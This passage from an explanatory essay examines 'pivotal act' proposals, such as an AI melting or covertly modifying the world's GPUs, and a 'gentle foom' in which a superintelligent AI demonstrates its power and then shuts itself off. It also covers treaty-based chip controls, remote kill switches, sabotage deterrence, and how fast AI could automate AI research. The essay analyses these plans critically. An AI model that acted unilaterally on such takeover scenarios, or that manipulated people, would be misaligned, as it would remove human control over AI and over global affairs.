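The idea resembles Arbital's example of fifty simulated researchers, but here people would have to develop the technology themselves, whereas in Arbital's example an aligned AGI designs the brain scanner. This avoids having to align an AGI first, but it probably takes much longer. If enhancement worked only before birth, the first enhanced researchers would need more than twenty years to grow up and train, and the ban would have to survive several changes of government in every major country.

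Scher and colleagues reject the quicker plan of having AI do the alignment research during a short pause. They argue that early AGIs might not be able to solve the problem and that more capable ones might not be safe enough to use. They consider relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble, though they don't claim that it must fail.

### Attempts to revise the act

Some people kept looking for a better pivotal act. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised the GPU example for focusing on hardware instead of people and power. The post's author argued that people would start making GPUs again unless the AI suppressed humanity forever. An AI that could do that would have many ways to stop rival projects and would not need to attack GPUs.

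The author proposed a "gentle foom", in which an aligned AI becomes superintelligent, demonstrates its power without hurting anyone, explains the danger and how governments could regulate AI, and then switches itself off, leaving humanity to decide what to do next. This resembles Critch's hope that companies would demonstrate surprising abilities to influential outsiders, but Critch wanted them to do so well before AGI.

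The criticism is right that a ban on GPUs restricts people as well as chips, but "forever" goes too far, because the ban could end once somebody solves alignment. The AI in the gentle version is no easier to align, because it must become superintelligent and communicate with the whole world without manipulating anyone, and Yudkowsky regards manipulation as about the worst ability to try to align. If governments then failed to agree, every AI company would know that a rapid rise to superintelligence was possible, and nobody would be left to stop them.

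The same post mentions a later variant in which the AI subtly modifies the GPUs, instead of burning them, so that nobody can train an AI on them. The author attributes it to Yudkowsky but marks the wording as approximate, and no statement by Yudkowsky himself has been found. The variant would do less damage, since hospitals and film studios could keep using their GPUs. But the modified chips would have to distinguish AI training from other calculations, and the AI would also have to modify every new chip.

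Scher and colleagues want something similar, but with the owners' knowledge. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables would let a data centre run AI but not train it. They also suggest chips that the agreement's council could switch off remotely, and they mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. They think it would take another two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a government that tries to cheat in secret.

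### Deterrence by sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a different proposal from 2025, states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state would know this in advance and therefore hold back. The proposal involves neither an aligned AI nor a worldwide halt. Its name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear strategy that one of Yudkowsky's defenders had compared to a pivotal act.

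A project planning to melt the world's GPUs would be an obvious target under this strategy. It would be seeking the kind of unchallengeable advantage that states had threatened to prevent, and they would have strong reason to strike before its AI was ready. Christiano had made a similar point in 2022, saying that states would see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence.

An agreement is also meant to close gaps left by sabotage between states. AI improves gradually, so rivals may not recognise when a project has gone too far, and they might notice too late if research suddenly accelerated. A successful attack delays one project without stopping the others. Deterrence also lets every state keep developing AI at a pace its rivals will tolerate, and any of them could still lose control of what it builds. Scher and colleagues would permit many of the same attacks, but they would first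 define what is forbidden and give states ways to prove they are complying.

### The premises in late 2026

Yudkowsky's 2021 argument assumed that a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years before it spread. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and are close in capability. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind.

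This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that the technology would spread quickly much better than it fits the older idea of a single project far ahead of everyone else, and it leaves little time for a pivotal act. However, the comparison covers only public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

A small lead could still become a large one if AI starts to do most AI research. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the leader has done as much work as it would have done in 30 months at its old pace. If research becomes only one and a half times faster, the leader has done four and a half months of work, and its rivals remain close behind.

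Forecasts differ on how soon AI could take over AI research. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2033. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that AI was already speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop, and that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

Faster automation would also weaken the draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues designed to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. They warned that after that point, governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. If one of those models had open weights, governments could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

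MIRI's own staff wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that they were uncomfortable ruling out the arrival of an AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for a halt. But tens of thousands of people signed a statement that year calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported building it.

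Campaigners are still asking governments for such a ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The older vocabulary seems to have stayed mostly within AI safety forums. No known news report from October to December 2026 describes current events as a "pivotal act" in Yudkowsky's sense.
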